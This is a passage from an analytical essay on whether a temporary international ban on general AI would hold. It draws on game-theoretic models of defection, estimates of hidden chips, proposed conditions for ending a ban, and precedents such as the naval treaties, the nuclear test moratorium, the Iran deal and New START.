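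Gan's follower doesn't need many chips. Its own research goes about as fast as it would with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group's forecasters think a project of about that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Gan's follower only has to reach the leader's frozen level, and it can also copy from the leader and keep doubling its chips.

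How much China could hide is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the country's total. American inspectors would have to trace these chips without complete sales records. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them, but couldn't rule out sites of up to 100,000 if they were actively concealed.

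*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about controlling new chips, because few companies can make them and this is unlikely to change in the coming years. For a ban that must last several years, controlling the factories may therefore matter more than searching for hidden sites, since it would keep an undiscovered project from growing.

Inspected data centres pose a different danger, since their owner could openly turn them to forbidden work if the ban broke down. *Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra computing power that Plan A allows "dry tinder". A ban could instead limit the number of chips and leave research on algorithms freer. In the comments, a defender of the plan replied that a covert project can pick up better algorithms from everyone else, but not better access to chips. This is why Plan A lets computing power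 grow and restricts research. The two sides seem to be worried about different things, Davidson about an open collapse made more dangerous by the growth in inspected computing power, and the defender about a secret project.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasters, would make the growth in computing power reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the governments would destroy computing power built after the deal if the deal broke down. Each side could hold a switch to disable the other's new data centres, or they could build them in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Destroying the new computing power at a scheduled restart would also remove most of what had built up during the halt, but the owners would be unlikely to agree to that in advance.

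*AI breakout time* suggests tightening the limits as the danger grows. It would set them so that a skilled, well-funded team would need an estimated two to three years to reach dangerous AI, in the hope that it actually takes at least one. If someone leaked a more efficient method, the authority in charge could order the most capable permitted models destroyed, or lower the number of chips anyone may hold. This would keep the time available to respond from shrinking, but each adjustment would require governments to give up models or chips they had been allowed to keep.

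### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast, and it is very sensitive to those choices. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be 32 months, and no halt could begin unless monitoring became more than 60 per cent cheaper. If the leader expected to get 60 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from the ban, and the last supportable date would be month 2.9. The speed of AI development matters less. Doubling the length of full-speed development from 18 months to 36 moves the date only to month 19.1.

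The threat to restart may not be credible. In the original example, restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2 to the leader, which outweighs the 0.8 it loses in money and added risk. But the game uses a 40 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, while Gan's own simulation gives 80 per cent. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather fall behind than join the race, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, but the ban can then be sustained only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the ban is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

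Governments could also respond to a violation without joining a race they fear. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. Gan's game leaves these out, so it probably understates how much a violator could lose if caught.

It also treats each review date as a separate decision, so governments can't reward a long record of clean inspections or punish a violation at the next renewal. It assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Gan expects that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier and that false alarms could make it harder. Even when both tests are met, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, because keeping the ban yields at most 1.0, and only if it detects the rival's cheating in time.

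The most important assumption is that a follower gains something by overtaking the leader temporarily. In Gan's simulation of an undetected breakout, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have had no reason to cheat. Gan's dates therefore apply when a government could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage, for example by disabling its rival's data centres before the restart.

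## When the end depends on a condition or a review

Gan's dates are all counted back from a restart in month 36. If a ban instead lasts until alignment is solved, nobody knows when it will end, so neither government has a last year from which to begin the backward induction. This is an advantage over a fixed date. But each side will eventually see that the end is near, probably one before the other, and somebody will then have to decide whether alignment has been solved.

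### A laboratory that finds the answer first

Suppose a conditional ban is in its fourth year. As in an earlier example, both governments think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, so building alone is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Both put the risk at 30 per cent, so neither is tempted to build. Then an American laboratory, working lawfully on small models, finds an alignment method that passes every test its researchers can think of. The researchers tell their government that the risk is now about 8 per cent.

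The American government could report the method to whoever judges the condition, but the judges might need a year to check it, and the Chinese would learn of it too. It could also keep the method secret and either keep to the ban or start building. To the Chinese, nothing seems to have changed, because a new idea adds no chips or buildings for inspectors to find.

But the Americans don't know whether they are first. A Chinese laboratory may have found the same method five months ago and also kept quiet about it. If the Americans wait, they can test and improve the method, but the Chinese could act first.

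### How long each side waits

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) studies the same problem in financial markets. In its model, investors discover one after another that a share is overpriced, and the price collapses once enough of them have sold. Each investor wants to sell just before the collapse, but doesn't know whether the others found out earlier or later. In equilibrium, each keeps the share for a fixed time after finding out, and the bubble can grow for a long time.

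Every investor in the model knows that the bubble will burst by a certain age even if nobody sells. If they also knew when it began, they would use backward induction and the bubble would burst immediately. They don't know when it began, so they have no shared end date to reason back from. Even after every investor knows that the share is overpriced, they don't all know that the others know.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (2002) builds on the same framework and includes the cost of betting against the price while waiting for others to join in. The higher this cost, the longer investors delay. A government with a secret AI project must likewise pay for it and risk discovery every month before it produces anything, which is a reason to delay even with a good method.

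*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) adapts the model from markets with thousands of investors to small groups, which is useful here because a ban may depend on two governments. Each player learns privately that conditions have changed. From then on, the payoff for moving keeps growing, but anyone still waiting when the game ends gets only what a move was worth at the time of the change. Moving before the change yields less than being left behind. This fits alignment fairly well, because building general AI first is no advantage until the alignment method works.

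This example uses illustrative numbers to apply Brunnermeier and Morgan's formula to two governments. The game ends when either one moves. Each month there is a 1 per cent chance that the method comes within reach, and each government then finds it at a random time in the next 12 months. The payoff for moving first grows by 2 per cent a month.

A government that has just found the method has about an even chance of being the second to find it. Waiting another month would add 2 per cent to its payoff. But its rival has about a 17 per cent chance of moving in that month, and being left behind would reduce the government's payoff by about 11 per cent. The expected loss is therefore 1.9 per cent, almost as much as the gain. This loss rises a little with each day of waiting, and after about eight days the government moves.

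| Both governments find the method within | Wait after finding it | Average time from the method coming within reach to the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 days | 4.3 months |
| 24 months | 1.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 36 months | 2.7 months | 14.7 months |

Most of the time in the last column passes before either government has found the method. In the 12-month case, there is a 96 per cent chance that the rival still doesn't know it when the first government moves. So a conditional ban avoids unraveling in its early years, but it may last only a few more days or weeks once one government knows the method.

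Inspections and penalties, which this calculation leaves out, would lengthen the wait. A large fixed prize for moving first would shorten it, possibly to zero. Brunnermeier and Morgan also show that players wait longer when more of them have to move before the game ends. A ban among six comparable powers would therefore be safer if it could survive two defections than if a single defection ended it.

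Brunnermeier and Morgan tested their model on 192 students in Berkeley, who traded in groups of six. A share price rose by 2 per cent about every half second, and the first three to sell got the current price. When the students learned at random times over 90 periods that the share was overpriced, the first seller waited 7 periods on average and the third waited 12. When they all found out within 50 periods, these waits fell to 4 and 7. The theory had predicted 23 periods in the first case and 5 in the second. The averages leave out the most patient students, because the round ended before they sold, so the true gap between result and prediction in the first case is smaller than it looks. A later experiment, *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, also found shorter delays than predicted, though the delays moved towards the prediction with practice, which governments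 would not get.

In the Berkeley sessions where students could see each sale, the average gap between the first and second sales was 4 periods, compared with 23 when they couldn't. The first visible defection from a ban would probably cause a similar rush.

News can have the same effect. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, an unexpected public event can set off a wave of selling even if it reveals nothing about the share's value, because each investor thinks the others may treat it as a signal. A leaked report that the judges were close to a decision could set off a wave of defections from a ban in the same way. If the selling fails to burst the bubble, investors learn that fewer of them were ready to sell than they had feared, and the bubble is stronger for a while. A false alarm could likewise strengthen a ban, provided nobody had done anything irreversible.

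### Whether sharing safety results would help

One remedy is to make laboratories share their alignment results as soon as they have them. Neither government could then have a method the other lacked, and if a race followed, both would at least enter it with the best available safety knowledge.

Sharing would not make the ban last longer, though. In the clock games, players wait less when they learn closer together in time. If the two governments in the example learned of the method on the same day, they would not wait at all, because both would think building was safe enough to be worthwhile and each would expect the other to start.

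Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, found much the same in research races. In their model, two firms improve an invention until one patents it. If each can see the other's progress, fear of coming second makes both willing to patent early, with a less developed invention. If progress is secret, neither knows how close the other is, and they wait longer on average.

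Secrecy slows this process but does not stop it. As time passes without a patent, each firm becomes more afraid that the other is about to finish, and is willing to settle for a weaker invention. In the tenth year of a ban with no known defection, a government might therefore build general AI with an alignment method that it would have rejected in the second year.

Sharing results would thus make a ban end sooner but more fairly. This seems a good trade if the method works, but if it doesn't, both governments will have relied on the same mistake. A duty to share results also needs a fast review. If the judges could confirm a result and begin an agreed restart within weeks, neither government would gain much by moving first. If they needed a year, both governments would spend it knowing that the end was near, which would weaken their restraint.

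That duty would be hard to enforce, because an alignment method can be a few pages of text and the laboratory that finds one has the most to gain by hiding it.

### What the condition could be

In June 2026, the information systems professor Jungpil Hahn criticised Anthropic's call for a pause because it set no criteria for ending the pause. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn asked what alignment research would have to achieve, how well people would have to understand what happens inside the models, and who would check. Hahn wrote that without answers, a pause is "merely a deferral".

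In a July 2026 paper, Finke ranks four standards for judging a condition that would end the ban. First, the condition should track the real danger even when interested parties try to manipulate it (accuracy). Second, it should leave states enough control over their own affairs (sovereignty). Third, everyone should be able to tell when it is met (verifiability). Fourth, similar conditions should ideally have worked in earlier treaties (precedent).

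| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Terms to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |

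Progress in safety research and preparedness is the only condition that gets a high mark for accuracy, but it is also the hardest to define. In one version, the states appoint a council of specialists and rely on its consensus. The council might compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the ban. Governments could easily reject the council's answer, because they may care more about other issues, such as unemployment, or be more willing to take risks.

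The council could instead judge narrower questions. Finke suggests a list of problems to solve, like the prize problems in mathematics, and describes three kinds of technical test. The strictest would require a mathematical proof that a system cannot cause certain harms, or a proven limit on how likely it is to cause them. Many developers think this is unachievable. Another would require researchers to explain a model's outputs completely in terms of concepts people can understand.

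The third test would measure how well a system resists people who try to make it produce harmful material. In one trial, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A ban that ended when a system passed the trial with paid testers would have ended on very weak evidence. Finke recommends none of these tests in particular and regards none as sufficient alone.

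An absence of accidents is easier to check, although it may be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its maker was at fault. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the condition would have to allow some incidents. Anyone who wanted to prolong the ban could also cause incidents on purpose. More importantly, a period without accidents from permitted systems is weak evidence of how safe the more capable, forbidden systems would be. Finke makes this point too, so the medium mark for accuracy seems too high.

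A ban could also end once states create a single global project to develop AI under joint control. If the condition requires a particular country to take part, that country can keep the ban in force by staying out.

Scher and colleagues combine several of these ideas. Their possible conditions include a long record of solved alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project. They add that leaders may first want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. Each concern is reasonable, but together they would give almost any government a respectable argument for extending the ban another year.

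Finke's own recommendation, the five-year ban with a possible two-year extension, leaves a new organisation to set the conditions for ending the ban. These must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The member states must then accept the conditions, because some will be more worried than the organisation and others less. Leaving the conditions open is sensible while nobody knows what they should be, but it means governments can again expect the ban to end at a set time, in year five or, if they expect an extension, year seven.

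### Who decides

Both plans would require the United States and China to agree on the decision, but they differ in what happens if the two countries cannot. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, and its council, which begins with only these two members, can amend it only by consensus. If either country refuses to loosen the limits, the ban continues. Under Finke's plan, the ban ends if either country refuses to agree to terms or to an extension.

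A veto that keeps the ban in place is valuable to any country that expects to do badly when development restarts. Suppose the United States has a good alignment method and a seven-month lead. China can keep American development frozen by voting "not yet" at every review. If it also has a secret project, each extra month helps it catch up. It wouldn't have to lie, because alignment is uncertain enough that some honest expert will always want more time. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, a government that has prepared well for a restart can reject every proposed condition and wait for the ban to lapse.

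A vote may also reveal what a government knows. If the Americans ask for caution at three reviews and then press for a restart at the fourth, the Chinese may conclude that the Americans have found a good method. In the clock games, everyone else rushes at that point. A government with a good method therefore has a reason to keep voting for caution while it prepares.

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. They also allow the head of the technical body to change the compute limits immediately when waiting would be a security risk, although the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. All member states may attend a review conference every three years, but the council still decides. These rules make tightening much faster than loosening, which is right if alignment is the main worry. But they do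 little for a government that correctly believes that the danger has passed and its rival is stalling.

Majority voting would prevent one country from blocking a restart, but it could end the ban too early. Many states would gain from cheaper and better AI, and few have the expertise to judge whether an alignment method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. Finke mentions a compromise in which a chosen group of members can approve the terms. But the United States and China seem unlikely to accept any arrangement in which others could outvote them on this question, and either could leave if it lost the vote.

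An independent auditor could also make the decision. Felstead describes a version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and decides when work must stop. This takes the decision away from rivals, but one company's failed test can still halt similar work at the others, so a company that had fallen behind might be willing to fail.

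Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard at satisfying the condition, whatever its purpose. If the test is published, they could train a system to pass it without making the system any safer in general. Judges could keep the questions secret or change them often, but companies and governments would then find the result harder to predict and could more easily call it unfair. A condition that is hard to game is usually also hard to verify, so some disagreement at the review is almost certain.

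### When nobody declares the condition met

A party may also break or leave a ban because it no longer believes the ban will ever end. This happened with commercial whaling. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision required the commission to assess its effects by 1990 and consider other limits.

The commission's scientists did most of what this required. They developed a procedure for calculating how many whales hunters could take without endangering a population, and the commission adopted it in 1994. But the members would not use it until they had also agreed on an inspection system, and those talks broke down in the 2000s. Lifting the moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can block it. By then, many members opposed commercial whaling altogether, even where it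 would not endanger a population. In 2018, a majority reaffirmed the moratorium and called for whale populations to recover to their levels before industrial hunting, which is a much more demanding aim than a sustainable catch.

Norway formally objected to the moratorium, which left it legally free to hunt, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that allowed it to hunt. Japan stayed for decades while catching whales under an exemption for scientific research. It left in June 2019, after the members voted 41 to 27 in September 2018 to reject its proposal to allow commercial whaling again. The commission has never lifted the moratorium.

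The whaling ban was a considerable success at protecting whales, and even after Japan left, the other members had no reason to start hunting. But if one major power left an AI ban, the others would have a strong reason to leave too. The whaling case mainly shows that scientists can meet a technical condition without bringing the end of a ban closer. A government deciding whether to sign an AI ban would have to consider both the text and how the other members might vote in ten years.

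Deep-sea mining is under a different kind of conditional ban. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, nobody may mine the international seabed commercially without a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which has spent more than a decade preparing the rules for such contracts. In 2021, the Pacific state of Nauru, which sponsored a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a clause that gave the authority two years to finish. The authority missed the July 2023 deadline. By mid-2025, more than 35 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

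The Metals Company then sought a permit from the United States instead of the authority. The United States has never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, and within days the company's American subsidiary applied for one to mine in the Pacific. The authority objected that only it could permit such mining, but its session that July again ended without rules. In January 2026, American regulators shortened the process by letting companies apply for exploration and commercial permits together.

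Finke's plan could fail in the same way, because it also relies on an organisation to write the terms on time. The deadline did not make members agree, but it gave an impatient company a date after which it could say that the process had failed, and the company could turn to a country outside the convention. AI developers could likewise move to a country outside a ban that had enough chips.

An exit clause can give a frustrated government a lawful alternative to cheating. Finke's four months' notice is short by the standards of other treaties. The clause is meant for emergencies, such as an outside country building a data centre that could match the members' own, and Finke would leave it out if no outsider could catch up. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Even then, other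 members could use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would stop a government from using withdrawal to get a head start, but a government that had given up on the review would probably stay in and cheat rather than accept them.

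## What happened under earlier agreements with end dates

Four arms agreements come closest to a temporary ban on general AI: the naval treaties between the world wars, the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. In each case it matters whether the parties expected the agreement to end, what they did before it ended, whether those actions were lawful, and whether the expected end helped cause its collapse.

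### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in Washington in February 1922 stopped most of this work. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930 and reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred the three largest navies from starting any new battleship until the end of 1936, except to replace one lost by accident.

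The Washington Treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a party had given two years' notice. One party's notice would end it for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, according to the treaty records of the UK Parliament, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Time magazine wrote that all the world had long expected the notice.

By then Japan was already preparing. The treaty had stopped its work on a 19-inch gun, and in 1934 its navy resumed work on very large guns. According to Navypedia, an online reference on warships, the Japanese considered 24 designs for a new battleship in 1934 and 1935. The smallest displaced 49,000 tons, 14,000 over the limit. The designers expected American battleships to stay small enough for the locks of the Panama Canal, so a much larger ship would be hard for the United States to match. By October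 1935 they had settled on nine 18.1-inch guns. They finished the design in March 1937, and the builders laid the keel of the first ship, the Yamato, that November.

None of this design work broke the treaty, which limited the ships a country could build or acquire but not what it could design. Each party had to tell the others when it authorised a battleship and when it laid the keel, but that duty ended when the treaty expired. The Allies did not confirm the true size of the Yamato's guns until after they reached Japan in 1945.

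In January 1936, Japan walked out of a London conference meant to negotiate a replacement for the treaties. A Japanese spokesman called the 1922 ratio unfair and said that Japan did not intend to start a race to build warships "unless naval competition is created by others" (*Naval Policy*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past). Three months earlier, Japanese designers had settled the main features of the largest battleships ever built.

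Japan also ordered support ships that it could turn into aircraft carriers, which the treaties also limited. Navypedia describes two submarine tenders from the 1934 building programme, the Tsurugisaki and the Takasaki, as designed for fast conversion. Article XIV of the Washington Treaty prohibited any peacetime preparation for converting ships into warships, beyond strengthening decks for guns of up to six inches, but it covered only merchant ships. The London Treaty exempted naval support ships from its limits if they met several conditions, including a top speed of no more than 20 knots. The tenders' listed speed was 29 knots, but the Tsurugisaki entered service in January 1939, when the condition no longer applied.

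The converted ships were less useful than Japan had hoped. Their diesel engines performed badly and needed replacing, and the conversions were much more extensive than the pre-war plans had allowed for. According to a naval history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, which covers these two ships and a third tender, the results of Japan's quick conversions were discouraging.

Britain prepared too, and did so openly. In July 1936, the navy minister told Parliament that work on two battleships would begin as soon as the treaty allowed, as reported in Papers Past's *Naval Building* (1936). Shipyards laid both keels at the start of January 1937. Papers Past's *New Battleships* carries the official announcement, dated 1 January, the day after the treaty expired. The plans had taken more than eighteen months, according to another report in Papers Past, and work on the gun mountings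 was under way by December. The British must therefore have started designing the ships by about mid-1935, soon after Japan gave notice. They kept the ships to 35,000 tons.

Britain, Japan and the United States all waited until 1937 to lay a battleship keel. Italy, which could lawfully build some replacements, began two in 1934 that were well over the size limit. If the agreement had fully unraveled, countries would have started building new battleships years earlier. One likely reason they didn't is that battleships are hard to hide and slow to build. The British expected theirs to be ready in the spring of 1940, more than three years after construction began, so if a country had cheated by starting six months early, its rivals would have had plenty of time to respond. Designing ships early, by contrast, cost little, broke no rule and revealed nothing.

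The expected end doesn't seem to have caused Japan's departure. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, traces strong and growing opposition to the limits among Japanese naval officers during the 1920s, which led to a violent clash inside the navy over the London Treaty. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, thinks the navy had sound strategic reasons to want to leave. Fatton also thinks civilian leaders should still have put diplomacy first, and that they failed to because the navy had too much political power. A treaty with no end date would have met the same opposition from the navy, so the date mainly determined when Japan could leave lawfully.

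Finke counts the Washington Treaty as a relative success, and this is part of the case for sometimes leaving out a withdrawal clause. (Finke's appendix misdates Japan's notice of withdrawal.) The record partly supports this view, because no country could lawfully leave before the end of 1936 and none did.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, by the National Security Archive's count. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from 31 October, while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the talks but not the moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a physicist who had helped run the tests. Soviet tests nevertheless stopped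 on 3 November. There was no treaty requiring the halt and no inspectors to verify it.

The nuclear testing moratorium was at first meant to last one year. The United States extended it by two months, to 31 December 1959, because Eisenhower and Khrushchev were about to meet. The Soviet Union then announced that it would not test again until another country did. Time pointed out that the United States now had to either leave the moratorium in place or accept the propaganda loss of being the first to resume testing.

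Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that the moratorium would expire in two days and that the United States considered itself free to test, but would announce any resumption in advance. Its laboratories would continue to develop weapons in the meantime. From January 1960, the halt therefore had no end date and depended on an American promise to give notice and a Soviet promise not to resume testing first. It lasted another 20 months, longer than it had lasted with an end date.

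On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of 45 nuclear tests in 65 days, including the largest bomb ever exploded. According to the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), American intelligence agencies judged within a week that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, after preparing the test sites for many months in case they needed them. Time's *The Atom* reported that most experts put the preparation at a year or more.

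Neither side had promised to stop preparing for tests, so preparing was not a breach. The Soviet Union broke its promise when it tested, although it pointed out that France, an American ally, had been testing since February 1960.

The Soviet Union does not seem to have been racing to resume testing before the Americans. The intelligence agencies noted that by July or August the United States had apparently not decided to resume soon, so Soviet leaders had to choose whether to test without the cover of an American test. They would have preferred the United States to go first. In the preemption games described earlier, each side fears coming second, but here going first would hurt a country's standing in world opinion, which had helped to hold both sides back. By the summer of 1961, the Berlin crisis and the Soviet military's wish to work on missile defences outweighed that concern.

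The Americans were much less ready. They had dismantled most of what they needed for testing in Nevada and the Pacific. A Los Alamos report in an archive kept by the rights group ICAAD records that the order to prepare for underground tests reached Nevada on 1 September, the day the Soviet series began. The first American test followed on 15 September, according to the Nevada National Security Site. But the Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the Nevada tests as low in yield and mostly underground. The Americans could not begin larger tests in the atmosphere for another seven months.

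President Kennedy explained the consequences of the new Soviet tests in a televised address in March 1962, published as The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). The Soviet Union had by then tested 30 weapons of about a megaton or more, while the United States had tested 20 before the moratorium. Kennedy said that the new tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority, but had supplied enough data for two or three years of further work. He warned that another series might then give it a dangerous advantage if the West did not respond. The full intelligence assessment, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), also judged it very unlikely that the new designs could enter service within a few months. The Soviet Union needed years to exploit its head start, and the United States resumed testing in that time.

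Kennedy ruled out another halt to testing without inspections. Some people had proposed trying one while keeping American test teams on standby. Kennedy replied that the government had studied the idea thoroughly and found it impossible, because good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never take place.

In Gan's model, the leader starts with a response window of 12 months. If restarting took nearly eight months, about as long as the United States took to return to atmospheric testing, only about four would remain for inspectors. That is less than the critical window of 6.89 months, so the halt could never begin. A ban on general AI would probably preserve more readiness than the moratorium did, since most proposals would let companies keep running their existing models, and they would need engineers and data centres to do so. A permanent halt to all advanced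 AI research would leave readiness closer to what it was in 1961.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American government adopted a programme called Safeguard C to stay ready to resume the banned tests, and the programme's managers commissioned Ogle's history as a guide. According to the history's 1985 foreword, underground testing had maintained only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would require.

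### The nuclear deal with Iran

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The limits took effect in January 2016 and were due to end in stages. They increased the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb to about a year, from two or three months.

| Provision | Due to end |
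|---|---|
| The UN resolution behind the deal, with the power to restore UN sanctions | October 2025 |
| A ceiling of 5,060 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent, and a stockpile of at most 300 kilograms | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of the workshops that make centrifuge parts | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | January 2041 |
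| Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons | No end date |

President Obama told NPR in April 2015 that the more relevant fear was about years 13 to 15, when Iran might have advanced centrifuges and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero". The deal itself allowed some of the preparation. From about the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, without rotors.

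Critics concluded that Iran had no need to cheat. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that nearly all the restrictions would lapse in about a decade. Iran, he said, could then lawfully build a large enrichment industry, with more money and no sanctions, and be only weeks from a bomb.

Obama replied in the same interview that without a deal Iran would immediately be two or three months from a bomb, so the agreement provided more than ten years of safety. He said that at the end of that period a future president would know far more about the Iranian programme and could still use force. Defenders added that several kinds of inspection would continue after the limits on enrichment ended, and that a government may change a lot in 15 years. These are good reasons to prefer the deal to nothing, but none of them contradicts the critics' main point about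 what Iran could do once the limits ended.

Nobody found out who was right, because President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. International inspectors reported that Iran was still within the main limits then and remained so for about another year. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by April 2021. Astral Codex Ten cites the deal, which "barely made it two years", as evidence that a slow AI agreement would probably collapse. The deal is fair evidence that agreements are fragile, but Iran did not defect to be ahead when the deal expired.

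The end dates may still have done some damage. When Trump left the deal, he called the provisions that ended the limits "totally unacceptable", and four months earlier he had demanded that the limits never expire. If he meant it, the end dates helped lead the United States to leave because it feared what Iran would do once the limits ended, rather than leading Iran to leave because it stood to gain. In the models in earlier sections, governments break a ban only to get ahead. But a government may also leave early because it expects to do badly when the ban lifts and would rather have the confrontation now. It is uncertain how much the dates mattered, because Trump also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and had campaigned against the deal.

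The end date clearly affected the last months of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany could restore UN sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto, but only until 18 October 2025. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then restricted inspections. The three European governments offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let the inspectors back in and resumed talks. Iran did not satisfy them, so on 28 August they started the 30-day procedure for restoring sanctions. UN sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired.

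On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that the UN resolution had expired with all its restrictions, but the Europeans and the United States maintained that the older resolutions were back in force.

An AI ban whose sanctions expired on the same day as its limits could produce a similar rush. A suspected government would have reason to delay inspectors until the deadline, and its rivals would have reason to impose sanctions before they finished investigating. This is another reason for penalties to outlast the ban.

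### New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. It was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five. The two governments extended it by the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. From then on, both knew that it would end on 5 February 2026.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and accused the United States of not complying. It stopped exchanging data and refused inspections, but said it would observe the treaty's limits on the number of nuclear weapons. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid.

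In September 2025, President Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for one year after the treaty expired. In October, Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", according to the NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. But in an interview published in January 2026, Trump seemed content to let the treaty expire and promised a better one.

New START expired on schedule, leaving the United States and Russia with no limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026). The same day, Trump called for a new, modernised treaty, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), he had talked about such negotiations since 2019 without producing a plan, and none were under way.

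RFE/RL reported that on 6 February an American official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate. It also reported an understanding that both sides would act responsibly. Later that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, another American official said the United States had proposed talks among several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes reports that the two governments would work on a successor as somewhat encouraging, but says both seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

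They could do so without building new warheads. The treaty limited warheads on missiles and bombers but not those in storage, so each side could lawfully keep a reserve while the treaty was in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could raise the number on its land-based missiles from 400 to at most 800, though adding the last of them would take several years. The United States could add warheads sooner to its submarine missiles, which carry four or five each on average and have room for eight.

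Both sides knew the exact end date for five years and had the means to get ahead, yet neither is known to have made a large early build-up. (The US State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.) Most likely, getting extra warheads a few months early was worth very little, because a country with a few hundred more still could not attack the other without suffering terrible retaliation.

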